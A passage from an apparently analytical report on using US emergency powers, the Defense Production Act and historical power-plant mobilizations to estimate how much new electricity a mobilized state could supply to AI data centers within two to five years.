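Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and several public interest groups have challenged the Campbell order in a federal appeals court, and Washington State has challenged the Centralia order in another. Washington and the Centralia plant's owner agreed in 2011 to close it by 2025, and state law bans coal power from 2026. Earthjustice's *The Trump Administration Forces Power Plants to Continue Burning Fossil Fuels* argues that section 202(c) applies only to war and unexpected events such as hurricanes, so it cannot cover a closure planned years in advance. If the courts agree,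 a government could still use the section in a war or a sudden crisis, but not to manage a slow rise in demand from data centers. The department has continued to renew its orders despite the lawsuits.

### Determinations without new money

In March 2026 the president gave the Energy Department more authority under the Defense Production Act (DPA). The Federation of American Scientists describes this as the power to allocate contracts under Title I, while Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes it as authority to offer companies financial incentives. Only the power to allocate would let the department move a turbine from one buyer to another. The projects it has announced since then have all involved money.

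On April 20 the president signed five determinations under Title III. They cover coal and other always-available power plants, large energy infrastructure, grid equipment, petroleum, and natural gas, but provide no new money. The grid determination finds that, without federal help, American industry cannot supply transformers, transmission lines, circuit breakers and the special steel in transformer cores in time. Akin Gump's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department of Energy Action* (2026) explains that the president also waived most of the conditions on Title III spending, so the department can, for example, fund a project without first notifying Congress and waiting.

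President Biden had made a similar determination about transformers in June 2022, and four years later they were still scarce. Companies need orders or financing to build factories, and a presidential determination alone provides neither.

The Energy Department has drawn on a $1 billion fund that Congress created for DPA purchases in July 2025. By late October 2026 it had announced these commitments:

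| Project | DPA money | Effect on power supply |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrades at 13 coal plants | Up to $425 million | Mainly preserves existing capacity |
| Coal export terminal in Oakland, California | Up to $75 million | None in the United States |
| Transmission lines in Virginia and West Virginia | Up to $50 million | About 290 MW of transmission capacity after two years |
| Constitution Pipeline, Pennsylvania to New York | $42 million | More gas for power plants |

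The $592 million total is about what Anthropic pays in two weeks to rent computing at the Colossus sites. At current prices it would buy 0.2 to 0.3 GW of combined-cycle capacity. Only the transmission project directly expands the grid, and its 290 MW would supply less than a quarter of what Colossus 2 needs on a hot day. Some of the money may replace other federal support. *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that the department turned to the DPA as a Biden-era infrastructure grant was running out.

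The Defense Department has requested far more, about $30.4 billion of DPA money for fiscal year 2027. Even if Congress approved all of it, most would not go to electricity, because the largest items the Congressional Research Service lists are chemicals, critical materials and missiles.

In August 2026 the administration declared a further emergency and restricted foreign equipment on the power grid. The April determination had listed dependence on imports as a weakness, and the restrictions may encourage companies to build American factories. Until those factories open, the restrictions will worsen the shortage if they keep out equipment that utilities would have bought. A government preparing for a long conflict might accept a worse shortage, but one trying to power data centers within two years would probably import whatever equipment it could get.

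### Emergency measures and private construction

American developers added roughly 50 GW of generating and battery capacity in 2025 and planned more than 80 GW for 2026. Solar panels account for about half of the 2026 plan and would supply an average of about 11 GW at a 25% capacity factor. The rest is mostly batteries, wind turbines and gas plants. Developers had planned nearly all of these projects before the emergency or for commercial reasons, and the declaration did not count wind and solar as energy.

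The emergency's main effect has been to keep open 4.9 GW of plants that would otherwise have closed. That equals a tenth of one year's capacity additions. The share is larger for firm power, because a working coal or gas plant can run at night, but several of the units are old and unreliable.

The Energy Department says the country saved over 17 GW of coal power from closing in 2025, but its orders covered only 3.7 GW of coal at the end of that year. The other 13 GW or more must be plants whose owners postponed closing them without an order. Federal policy may have influenced some of those decisions, for example by relaxing pollution rules, but rising demand and higher power prices also gave owners a reason to keep plants open.

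Private builders have also supplied the fastest new power for AI. xAI installed 1.8 GW of temporary turbines for Colossus 2 in a year without federal emergency powers. That is more than a third of the capacity that all the federal orders together have preserved.

### Moving data centers to backup power

Emergency powers can also take grid power away from AI. On October 11, 2026, PJM asked for help because many power plants and transmission lines were due to be out of service for fall maintenance while demand was high. The next day, energy secretary Chris Wright issued an order for October 13 to 16. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions* (2026), the order let PJM direct backup generators to run as a last resort, just before or during the most severe level of grid alert, when an operator may have to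 cut off customers. Combs (2026) describes the order in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* as authority to move large users onto backup power.

Data centers have generators, usually diesel, in case the grid fails. If a 100 MW site switches to its own generators, other customers can use the 100 MW it was drawing from the grid. Air permits normally limit how often the generators run, but a section 202(c) order can override the limits.

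Before the October order, the department had issued similar orders for Texas, PJM and the Carolinas during the January cold spell, and one in May that named data centers. In PJM's region, such orders were in effect for seven periods between January and October, about 40 days in all. PJM could use the authority only as a last resort, so data centers would have spent far fewer than 40 days on backup power. Even if every chip at a site had stopped for the full 40 days, the site would have lost about 11% of a year's computing.

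An AI site with enough generators and fuel could keep training, but one that had installed little backup to save money would have to slow down or pause. So far, the government has put other customers ahead of data centers when power is scarcest.

The same arrangement could help AI grow. The Energy Department estimates that the country has more than 35 GW of unused backup generation, slightly more than all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need. Grid operators could connect new data centers sooner if the data centers agreed to run on their own generators at peak hours. Researchers at Duke University estimated that this kind of flexible demand could make room for 76 GW of new load. However, most backup generators belong to hospitals, factories and other users, and are not designed to run for weeks.

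### Bills, pollution and favoritism

Feaster estimated the extra cost of the plant orders at $300 million or more by June 2026. That would be about $2 per household if all American households shared it, but customers in the affected regions pay it, including some in states that never wanted the plants. Pete Wyckoff, a Minnesota energy official, told Utility Dive that forcing the Michigan plant to stay open "is nuts."

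If the department extended its orders to many more plants, the cost would reach an estimated $3 billion to $6 billion a year, according to a study that Earthjustice commissioned and describes in *Independent Report Finds that the Trump Administration’s Orders to Keep Coal-Fired Power*. The upper estimate is for 90 plants, including some with no scheduled closing date, and equals about $45 per household. Earthjustice also warns that owners might announce closures they do not intend so that customers will cover their losses. That is a reasonable worry about any program that pays plants to stay open, though a state could limit the problem by auditing each plant's costs.

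The harm from pollution is harder to estimate in dollars. Campbell's owner and Michigan's utility regulator had agreed in 2022 that closing the coal plant would reduce harm to public health. Backup generators are often diesel engines close to homes, and the emergency orders let them exceed their permits when demand is highest, often on hot days with poor air quality. Running them this way for a few days a year would do limited damage, but doing so all year to supply data centers would do much more.

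Critics also say that presidents use emergency laws for ordinary politics. Grabow (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defense to subsidize favored industries. The October announcements fit that description, since administration officials presented the pipeline and transmission projects alongside Republican congressmen who were up for reelection a few weeks later, and New York officials had opposed the pipeline. Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, points out that the DPA itself favors renewable energy, which the emergency declaration excluded. Estimates of mobilization speed should allow for some of the money going to projects that add little power.

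### Proposals to go further

Several proposals would use federal powers more directly for AI. In its July 2025 report *Build AI in America*, Anthropic estimated that the US AI sector would need at least 50 GW by 2028. It recommended building data centers on federal land, shortening environmental reviews and using federal authority to speed up transmission lines and grid connections. The administration has since adopted some of these recommendations. The plants it has kept open total 4.9 GW, about a tenth of Anthropic's estimate, and the government has not reserved any of that power for AI.

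IFP has proposed "special compute zones," areas where the federal government would work with companies to build AI clusters of 5 GW or more. The government would help with permits and scarce equipment, and the companies would accept stricter security in return. Concentrating on a few places would let the government plan pipelines, transmission lines and power plants together, as the Atomic Energy Commission did at Paducah and Portsmouth. Companies building in the zones would still compete with other buyers for turbines, and nearby residents would have less say over what gets built.

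A more drastic step would give AI priority over other users, either for equipment under Title I or for electricity from existing plants. The president would probably have to declare AI essential to national defense and show that companies could not get what they needed on the market. Opponents would have a strong political argument and perhaps a legal one, because the government has justified its plant orders as a way to protect households.

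By contrast, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026) urges PJM to make large new users pay for the generation and infrastructure they need. This would protect other customers from higher bills, and AI companies could easily afford it. But they would have to wait for new plants, whereas priority over existing power could supply them within months at other customers' expense.

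## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Governments and companies in a hurry have found power for a single favored user within months, built large power plants in two to three years, and enlarged national grids by 5% to 16% a year. They seldom built an individual plant much faster than usual. They saved time mainly before construction began, and they got most of the extra power by running old plants harder or building many new ones at once.

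The table counts months from the order, contract or approval that started each program, and for Colossus 2 from land clearing.

| Case | GW added | Months to first power | Months to full power | Yearly addition as share of existing capacity | Rules suspended | Source of equipment | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US utilities, 1939–1944 | 10 | 13 (Douglas Dam) | No end date | 5% | Few existed | American factories | Turbines and metals needed for ships and arms |
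| Uranium enrichment | 4.8 | 27 | 69 | 1% | Few existed | American factories | Late equipment, strikes |
| California, 2001 | 0.7 | 4 | 11 | 1% | Environmental review | Small turbines from stock or production | Financing |
| Japan, 2011 | Up to 2.8 | 4 or less | Unclear | Under 5% | Formal environmental assessment | Idle, borrowed and new small machines | Machines available at once |
| South Africa, 2020 | 0.28 of 2.0 | 39 | Not reached | 0.1% | None | Solar panels and batteries | Permits, financing |
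| Egypt, 2015–2018 | 14.4 | About 18 | 38 | 11% | Competitive tender | Siemens factories short of orders | Skilled labor, then gas |
| China, 2025 | 543 | About 36 (coal) | Continuing | 16% | None | Chinese factories | Transmission, demand |
| Colossus 2 | 1.8 | 8 | 16 | 0.1% of US capacity | Air permits, under a disputed exemption | Rented and new small turbines | Turbines for rent |
| US emergency since 2025 | Almost none (4.9 kept open) | 4 | Continuing | 0.4%, counting plants kept open | Pollution limits, some review periods | Plants due to close | Little money for new plants |

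(The shares for California and South Africa assume grids of roughly 50 GW each. Japan's is a share of TEPCO's peak demand in 2010. The months for uranium enrichment are Shawnee's, where TVA got approval for the last six units 18 months after the first four.)

### Three kinds of speed

Supplying one priority user, adding plants in one place and expanding a national system are different tasks with different limits. People often compare the numbers from these cases as if they measured the same thing.

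A state can supply one user as quickly as it can take power or machines from others. Colossus 1 started running in four months. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) estimates that it now has 340 MW of computing equipment, more than the 269 MW that Oak Ridge drew at its wartime peak. Neither site needed a much bigger national grid, since Oak Ridge used 0.9% of American electricity and Colossus 1 uses a far smaller share.

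At a single location, the slowest step determines how long the project takes, and urgency shortens that step only somewhat. Morehouse wrote in *Regularization of Business Investment in the Electric Utility Industry* (1954) that a major power plant took at least three years to build and bring into operation. TVA started Shawnee's first unit 27 months after authorization, perhaps nine months faster. The saving may be smaller, because Morehouse probably meant whole plants rather than first units. In Egypt, a block took about as long as Siemens considers normal.

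Expanding a national system requires factories, fuel and trained crews on a much larger scale. Whether the aim is more capacity or more electricity also matters, because the two can grow at different rates. Between 1939 and 1944, American utilities' capacity grew by about a quarter, while the country's electricity use grew by 74%, according to the Census Bureau. In China, capacity has recently grown faster than output. Yicai reports that capacity grew by 10.9% in the year to October 2026, but the average plant ran 2,406 hours in the first ten months, 8% fewer than a year earlier. Together, these changes imply that output rose by about 2%, in line with the official figure for generation.

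Confusing these kinds of speed leads to bad forecasts. Multiplying xAI's pace at Southaven by 50 sites gives almost 90 GW in a year, but the rental companies have far fewer turbines than that would require.

### Existing supply first

In most of the cases, existing plants supplied the extra power before new ones did. American utilities ran their plants harder during the war. China reopened coal mines, and TEPCO repaired damaged stations while its customers cut their use. Paducah was enriching uranium in 1952, according to the Department of Energy, although neither of its dedicated power plants started a unit until 1953. Egypt got through its first summers with repairs, imported fuel and small turbines at existing stations. In California, reduced electricity use helped more than the new peakers did. One of the quickest large projects on the state's schedule was the 450 MW modernization of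 an old plant at Huntington Beach, which the state approved in May 2001 and expected to run in August. The current American emergency has relied almost entirely on old plants.

South Africa and Colossus are exceptions. Eskom was already cutting customers off and had no power to redirect. xAI started Colossus 1 in Memphis on mobile gas generators and got grid power later because of what the head of the city's utility called "the physical realities of what our utility system can provide" (Fortune, 2025). It rented those first generators, so the project still relied on existing machines, though not on existing power supply.

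The gain from running plants harder depends on how much of their capacity is unused. American power plants now produce about 40% of what they could at full capacity, close to the 38% for utilities' plants in 1939. But today's plants include solar and wind, which cannot run harder on demand.

### Permits, machines and guaranteed buyers

Waiving permits saved a lot of time when the machines were ready. This was true of California's peakers and TEPCO's borrowed turbines, and of xAI's turbines, which ran without air permits. Larger plants gained less. In 2001 the California Planning & Development Report listed five plants of at least 500 MW, totaling 3.3 GW, that already had their permits and were scheduled to open 24 to 38 months after approval.

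Faster approval alone has not delivered power quickly in China or the United States. Chinese coal plants take about three years even when approval takes only a couple of months, and shorter federal reviews in the United States have led to little new power since 2025. In South Africa, by contrast, Karpowership had finished floating power plants but could not get permission and financing to use them. We cannot use the wartime and Cold War programs to test how much permits matter, because their builders had few permits to wait for. Egypt's experience suggests that purchasing rules can delay a plant as much as permits can, since the Dairut plant, which went through a tender, slipped by five years.

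In several of the cases, a guaranteed buyer was as important as legal power. Morehouse estimated that electric utilities needed $3 to $7 of plant for each dollar of yearly revenue, so they had to raise much of the money from outside investors. The Atomic Energy Commission's contract, Egypt's state guarantee and China's capacity payments all reassured lenders or builders that someone would pay. California offered most developers of peaker plants no comparable long-term security, and some gave up. The American government has had broad emergency powers since 2025 but has made few purchase commitments and added almost no capacity.

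A guarantee helps most when the builder has equipment and permits but cannot carry the financial risk. During the Second World War, metal was scarcer than money, and the government's priority ratings decided who could build. TEPCO and xAI could pay for their own equipment. South Africa offered long contracts, but they were no use to projects without permits.

### Identical units

Building identical units in parallel produced the most capacity per year, but it was not the quickest way to get the first few hundred megawatts. Egypt's twelve blocks, the eleven generators in the Ohio Valley and China's coal plants benefited from repetition. Repetition also helped with successive projects, as when TVA reused Cherokee Dam's design at Douglas. South Africa's first emergency power came from three solar and battery plants that a single developer built together.

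TEPCO and xAI instead took whatever generators they could get. TEPCO's list ranged from 1 MW engines to large gas turbines, and Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* describes a mix of turbine models from several manufacturers at Southaven. Mixed fleets are harder to maintain, but a buyer who insists on one model has to wait for the factory to build it. California's peaker program was too small to show whether standardization made a difference, and too little has been built in the current American emergency to tell.

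### Small systems and large percentages

The same project is a much larger addition relative to a city's power system than to a country's. 512 Pixels' *Musk Confirms Second Memphis xAI Site Could Use One Gigawatt of Power* quotes local reporting that puts the Memphis utility's record demand at about 3,500 MW. The turbines at Southaven equal half of that, but only 0.1% of American capacity. TVA during the war and Egypt after 2015 also grew much faster than American utilities as a whole did in wartime.

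A small power system does not necessarily grow quickly, as California, Japan and South Africa show. China is the opposite exception, since its system is the world's largest and still grew quickly. Mercom India's *China Installed 1.2 TW of Solar, 650 GW of Wind Capacity* reports that China added 543 GW in 2025, an increase of 16%. Much of that was solar. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026) reports that thermal capacity, mostly coal, grew by only 6%. American utilities expanded at about the same rate in their best war years.

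Manufacturing capacity relative to the size of the grid explains these results better than grid size alone. Egypt could buy turbines on a world market where factories were idle, and China has built an enormous manufacturing industry of its own. The American enrichment program added only about 1% a year to national generating capacity, but utilities were also expanding for their other customers at the time.

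### How far the cases transfer to AI

AI companies want very large loads in a few places, which suits an emergency program. The uranium enrichment plant at Paducah is a precedent for even larger loads. It came to use about 3,000 MW, according to EBSCO's *Kentucky's uranium enrichment facility*, roughly two and a half times what the biggest AI site needs now. AI's steady demand also keeps generators running, which makes them easier to finance. But it makes AI harder to supply from the savings that worked in California and Japan, where customers mostly cut their use at peak hours.

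Developers can also choose sites fairly freely, including retired power plants, whereas utilities in 2001 and 2011 had to serve homes and factories where they already stood.

The price of turbines is not much of an obstacle either. At $1,000 to $2,000 per kilowatt, the 1.8 GW of turbines at Southaven would cost $1.8 billion to $3.6 billion. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion, so paying double for the turbines would raise the cost of the site by about 10% at most. This lets one company outbid other buyers, but a state trying to equip the whole industry still needs more turbines.

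Skilled labor is a greater concern. Time's *1940, The First Year of War Economy* questioned whether Westinghouse and General Electric could find enough skilled workers for the 6.1 GW that utilities planned to add in 1941 and 1942. Utilities added roughly 5.5 GW, but they and their suppliers built steam plants every year, whereas American crews now get more practice with solar farms and batteries than with large steam and gas plants. Training helps, and Siemens (2018) reports that 600 Egyptian engineers and technicians were fully trained during its project. Overtime is a poor substitute for more workers. *War Production in 1944* describes a survey of factories that tried a ten-hour day. The survey found more absences, illness and accidents, and concluded that a 48-hour week was best.

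Equipment queues are longer now than in any of the earlier cases, and a priority order for turbines may only move the shortage to another part. In 1944, engine makers ran short of crankshafts first, then of pumps and castings. Factories can expand if they get money and time. American capacity for steel valves began expanding in 1941 and by 1944 had reached about five times its level before Pearl Harbor. An AI program with a similar schedule would benefit little from new factories in its first two years.

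Dependence on imports adds a political risk. An American priority order binds a factory in the United States but not Doosan's in South Korea, where the government may want the machines for its own use. Imports did not slow Egypt down, because its suppliers needed the work and their governments insured the loans. Relying on imports would be a more serious problem if several countries mobilized at once.

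### Successful programs are easier to find

Historians and companies write more about power programs that worked than about ones that stalled. Suppose ten states start similar programs, and three finish in three years while seven never finish. If only those three are well known, a typical program seems to take three years, even though only 30% of the programs finished.

Even the well-known programs often missed their targets. California had less than half of its planned peaker capacity running by the deadline, and Colossus 2 had about a third of what Musk had promised for April 2026. But American utilities added about 90% of what they had planned for 1941 and 1942, and the Egyptian and Cold War programs met their main deadlines.

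The same bias affects the choice of dates. SemiAnalysis credits xAI with building in six months what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months. Epoch AI's timeline for Colossus 2 shows cooling equipment for 200 MW in place about six months after land clearing began, but the first chips did not start running until about a month later.

Failed programs missing from these cases would distort an average much more than a maximum. Egypt would still have connected 14.4 GW in 38 months even if a hundred failures came to light. The best cases can therefore inform an upper bound, provided their conditions still hold. Egypt bought from idle factories, xAI rented from a small fleet, and China used an industry it had spent decades building. No state has had all three advantages at once, so these records cannot simply be added together.

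## How much power a mobilized state could give AI

A mobilized United States could probably supply AI with about 50 GW of additional power within two years and 135 GW within five. The upper bound is about 100 GW in two years and 280 GW in five, but chipmakers would probably deliver only enough chips to use 65 GW in the first two years. These figures are this report's own calculations, and several inputs are judgments.

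The estimates start in December 2026 and cover all power added for AI after that date, including what companies would have added without an emergency. The "central" figures are for a determined program with ordinary luck. The "high" figures are the upper bound, reached only if nearly everything goes well.

### Spare capacity on the existing grid

The quickest source is capacity that sits idle outside peak hours. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta et al., 2025) estimated how much constant new load the American grid could carry if operators could briefly cut that load back. The Duke University researchers used nine years of hourly demand from 22 grid regions that serve 95% of national peak load. They added the same new load to every hour and counted any demand above a region's highest past peak for that season as curtailment. Average demand was only 53% of peak demand, which left a lot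 of room for new load.

| Share of the new load's energy curtailed | New load the grid could carry (GW) | Hours a year with some curtailment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 | 85 |
| 0.5% | 98 | 177 |
| 1% | 126 | 366 |
| 5% | 215 | 1,848 |

At least half of the new load could keep running in 88% of the curtailed hours. At the 0.5% curtailment level, an AI site without backup power would lose less than two days' worth of computing a year.

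The method leaves out transmission. A region may have enough power plants at 3 a.m. but no line that can carry another gigawatt to where a developer wants it. Georg Rute, whose company sells software for getting more out of power lines, said in Power Magazine's *Duke Researchers* that congestion could easily wipe out most of the potential. Norris and colleagues warn that their results are not an accurate estimate of how much load the grid can take. They also say the figures might be too low because utilities keep reserves above the highest past peak.

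*Quantifying the hosting capacity value of workload flexibility for AI data centers* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) does include transmission limits, but only on a standard test network with three data centers. Flexible workloads raised the capacity that the network could host from 4.6 to 6.2 GW, or 34%. Most of the gain came from postponing work rather than moving it between sites. This suggests that flexibility still helps on a congested grid, but a test network cannot show how much of Duke's 98 GW the actual grid could host.

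Grid emergencies in PJM's region in 2026 are another reason for caution. Duke found the most room there, 18 GW at the 0.5% level, yet PJM operated under federal emergency orders during seven periods between January and October. The central estimate therefore reaches only 40 GW of the 98 GW, and takes five years to do so because substations take time to build. The high estimate reaches all 98 GW.

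The state could free more power for AI by cutting other users' consumption at peak hours. American summer demand peaks at about 777 GW, so a 1% cut frees 8 GW and a 4% cut frees 31 GW. Tokyo's customers cut their peak demand by 18% in 2011, but they had to sustain the cut for only one summer. Some of the cuts could come from cryptocurrency mines, which use perhaps 1% of American electricity and already have large grid connections.

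The country's 35 GW of unused backup generation adds nothing to this total. Its main use would be to power data centers during the hours of curtailment, and Duke's estimate already assumes that the new load can leave the grid in those hours, so adding the backup capacity would count the same power twice.

### Taking turbines from other buyers

The world's factories can make about 67 GW of gas turbines a year. BloombergNEF's *Global Gas Turbine Manufacturing Outlook*, which covers 44 assembly plants, projects that capacity will reach 102 GW a year by 2030. Three companies have about two-thirds of the capacity: GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan.

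GE Vernova had 116 GW under contract in July 2026, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026). Only 53 GW of that was firm orders, and the other 63 GW was slot reservations, which customers pay for to hold a place in the production schedule. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reported that the company was already taking reservations for 2031. *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026) gives backlogs of 69 GW for Siemens Energy and 35 GW for Mitsubishi. Together the three companies have about 220 GW to deliver, or five years of work at their current capacity.

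A priority order would let AI projects skip that wait, but other buyers would wait longer. Many of those buyers are American utilities that need the turbines to power homes and factories, and others are abroad. Argus Media reports that American and Middle Eastern orders have left other countries short, and that 10.7 GW of proposed gas plants in the Philippines probably have no turbines yet. The state could take slot reservations more easily than firm orders, since many customers with reservations have not started building.

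GE Vernova makes its large turbines in Greenville, South Carolina, and Belfort, France. An American priority order would bind only the Greenville factory. To get more turbines than American factories produce, the U.S. government would have to outbid foreign buyers or make deals with allied governments.

The calculation assumes that annual world turbine output rises steadily from 75 GW in 2027 to 102 GW in 2030 and that a turbine starts operating a year after delivery. A one-year lag is realistic for simple-cycle plants, which can add their steam sections later. All the turbines delivered in those four years, 354 GW worldwide, could therefore be running by the end of 2031. The central case gives AI a third of this capacity and the high case gives it half. Sites without a grid connection need spare units, so the central case then divides AI's share by 1.5 and the high case by 1.3. Half-built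 plants that already have their turbines add 3 to 8 GW.

### How fast the factories can grow

GE Vernova expected to reach an annual rate of 20 GW of turbines in the third quarter of 2026, and plans 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. It shipped only 3 GW in the second quarter, a rate of 12 GW a year. In GE Vernova's *2025 Investor Update* (2025), chief executive Scott Strazik said output could grow at two factories. The Greenville factory was getting about 400 new machines over two years, and a new labor contract let it schedule normal shifts on weekends. The Belfort factory could make another 2 GW a year of an older 90 MW model without new investment. The older model burns more fuel, but that would matter little to an AI company.

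Existing turbine factories can expand by about half in four years. S&P Global expects less, about 30% by 2030. A wartime government could probably speed this up with extra shifts, but the supply of parts now limits production more than final assembly does. BloombergNEF points to parts such as turbine blades grown from a single metal crystal, large forgings, special alloys and generators. Makers of small turbines derived from jet engines compete with aircraft makers for the same parts, so an order giving AI first claim on them could slow military aircraft production.

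The makers also hesitate because they remember the early 2000s, when they expanded for an American boom that then collapsed. In late 2025 GE Vernova saw no reason to go beyond 20 GW a year, Utility Dive reported, but it changed its mind within months. An analyst cited by Jaffe thinks the company will expand to 30 GW only if it gets enough firm orders. Mitsubishi's finance chief said that doubling production capacity did not mean the company was immediately seeking twice as many orders.

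Higher turbine prices could overcome much of this hesitation. In *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, Dean and Patel (2025) estimated that the three big makers would earn about $100 billion over five years from 100 GW of turbines, and that they invest about $5 billion a year across all their businesses. If AI companies paid double, the extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of that investment.

A government purchase guarantee might do the same for less. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, expects turbines to cost $600 per kilowatt in 2027, almost three times the 2019 price, according to Energy Central's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis*. At that price, guaranteeing sales of an extra 10 GW a year for ten years would cost $60 billion if nobody else bought the turbines, and less otherwise. GE Vernova said in January 2026 that it was in frequent talks with the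 Trump administration about raising output, according to Bloomberg Government's *GE Vernova and Trump Team in Talks on Making More Gas Turbines* (2026). But even a guarantee signed immediately would add few turbines before 2029.

### Engines, solar power and reopened plants

In the first year, most new generators would have to come from rental fleets and from makers of gas engines and fuel cells. The high case assumes 9 GW, about what SemiAnalysis has identified for SpaceX's 2027 plan, and the central case assumes 5 GW. Each later year adds only a similar amount or slightly more, because a rental fleet can be used only once and later supply has to come from newly made machines.

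Solar power with batteries avoids the turbine shortage. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) compared it with gas turbines and grid connections across the country. Each option's cost included the value of the computing a company loses while waiting for power. By that measure, a solar and battery system that supplied the chips with direct current was cheapest in 85% of locations, or 55% if gas turbines arrived sooner than expected. An earlier study cited in the paper estimated that permitting and construction would take two years.

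Batteries limit this option more than panels do. A 1 GW site needs 4 to 7 GW of panels, and about 15 gigawatt-hours of storage to get through a winter night. American developers planned to install about 24 GW of batteries in 2026. If those hold three hours of output on average, they would store about 70 gigawatt-hours, enough for 5 GW of data centers. The high case assumes that AI gets 3 GW of this supply in the first year and more than 12 GW a year by the end. That later rate would take more than twice as many batteries each year as the whole country planned to install in 2026. China makes most of the world's batteries and panels, so a conflict with China would rule out this option.

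Solar farms also need many workers. Dean and Patel mention 30,000 people and 20,000 acres to build a farm for a 1 GW site if the panels turn to follow the sun. With fixed panels, a few thousand people and 6,000 acres might be enough.

Reopened plants add the least. Federal orders are keeping 4.9 GW of old plants open, but these plants are already part of today's supply, so the orders prevent a loss without adding power. Owners have restarted or are restarting three closed nuclear reactors, which total a little over 2 GW. The high case also includes several retired coal and gas units that still have their equipment.

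### Transformers, workers and gas

Shortages of transformers, workers and fuel would affect several of these sources at once. Buyers waited two to five years for a transformer in mid-2024, up from less than a year in 2020, according to figures that Norris and colleagues cite. Siemens Energy plans to increase its transformer capacity by 50% by 2030 (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). A plant in Goldsboro, North Carolina, is doubling its output to 420 medium-sized transformers a year (Industrial Info Resources, *GE Vernova's Global Natural Gas Turbine Reservations and Order Backlog Grows*). On-site generation avoids the largest transformers but still needs smaller ones, because turbines and servers run at different voltages.

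Construction of OpenAI's 1.2 GW site at Abilene employed more than 5,000 people. At that ratio, building 50 GW at once would take more than 200,000 people, a quarter of whom might have to be electricians. The United States has about 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers. High pay could draw enough workers away from other projects, at least for a few years, but they would need to live near the sites.

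Gas is a more serious limit in the later years. In the high case, new turbines, engines and fuel cells would supply almost 150 GW by 2031 and burn between 22 and 36 billion cubic feet of gas a day, while the United States produces roughly 110 billion. Existing plants would also burn more gas because they would run for more hours. The country could get that much gas only by drilling as fast as in the best years of the shale boom while also cutting exports of liquefied gas and building pipelines. The high figure for five years is therefore barely possible.

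To allow for these shared limits and for projects that fail, the calculation takes a quarter off both totals.

| Power added for AI (GW), central / high | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months | 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare grid capacity | 10 / 20 | 22 / 45 | 32 / 70 | 40 / 98 |
| Peak-hour cuts to other users | 4 / 10 | 8 / 20 | 8 / 31 | 8 / 31 |
| New gas turbines | 3 / 8 | 20 / 37 | 38 / 69 | 82 / 144 |
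| Rented turbines, engines, fuel cells | 5 / 9 | 10 / 18 | 16 / 28 | 30 / 50 |
| Solar with batteries | 1 / 3 | 4 / 10 | 8 / 20 | 18 / 45 |
| Reopened plants | 1 / 2 | 2 / 5 | 3 / 7 | 3 / 8 |
| Sum | 24 / 52 | 66 / 135 | 105 / 225 | 181 / 376 |
| After taking off a quarter (rounded) | 18 / 40 | 50 / 100 | 80 / 170 | 135 / 280 |

Existing supply accounts for more than half of the central total in the first year but only about a quarter after five years.

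### The gas boom of 1999–2004 as a check

American companies have built gas plants on this scale before. After several states opened their electricity markets to competition, developers added roughly 200 GW of gas capacity between 1999 and 2004. Annual additions rose from about 10 GW in 1999 to almost 60 GW in 2002. Demand then fell short of developers' expectations. Many went bankrupt or sold their plants cheaply, and turbine factories lost most of their American orders.

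After the deduction, the high case needs about 140 GW of new gas turbines over five years, and the central case needs about 90 GW. Both are below the total added during the boom, so American crews could probably install that many if they had the turbines. The ramp-up is also plausible, since annual additions rose about sixfold in three years during the boom.

Two differences make the comparison less reassuring. Developers in 1999 had ordered many of their turbines before the boom became visible, whereas a mobilized state would start after other customers had reserved the next five years of production. The new plants also stood idle much of the time, while plants for AI would run day and night and burn far more gas per gigawatt. Still, the boom is better evidence than the wartime and Cold War programs of how fast the country could install turbines today.

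### Power or chips

Computing can grow only as fast as the scarcest of power, data centers and chips. Experts disagree about which of these limits AI now.

Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) calls energy the bottleneck, arguing that the country has enough electricity but cannot get it to the sites. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that he had chips he could not plug in because he lacked finished buildings close to power. xAI ran turbines without air permits, which also suggests that power was its bottleneck.

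Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought. Companies can pay for gas engines, solar power and other expensive sources because chips cost so much more. More electricity would not ease the shortage of memory for AI chips. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?*, written when the H100 was the newest chip, had traced chip shortages to a few components.

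Chip sales are the best evidence for the second view. The power needed to run all the AI chips in the world rose from about 30 GW at the end of 2025 to an estimated 55 GW a year later. If a lack of power had been stopping companies from using chips, we would expect them to have bought fewer or built up huge unused stocks. Some chips are in storage, but nobody has published a good count. Idle chips at one company could also result from scheduling, because data centers take two years to build and chips arrive every quarter.

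High prices for fast power are weaker evidence than they seem that power is the AI industry's main limit. Cleanview estimates that an AI data center earns at least $10 billion a year per gigawatt, so paying an extra $2.5 billion for a gigawatt of generators is worthwhile if it opens the site three months sooner. A company would pay that even if chips were the main limit for the industry as a whole, since its own chips lose value while they sit unused.

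Power seems to be the tighter limit at many individual sites, while chips seem to be the tighter limit on worldwide growth. A mobilization would relieve the power limit first, because the American government can redirect a turbine within months, but most AI chips are made in Taiwan and most of their memory in South Korea.

### Applying the scarcest input

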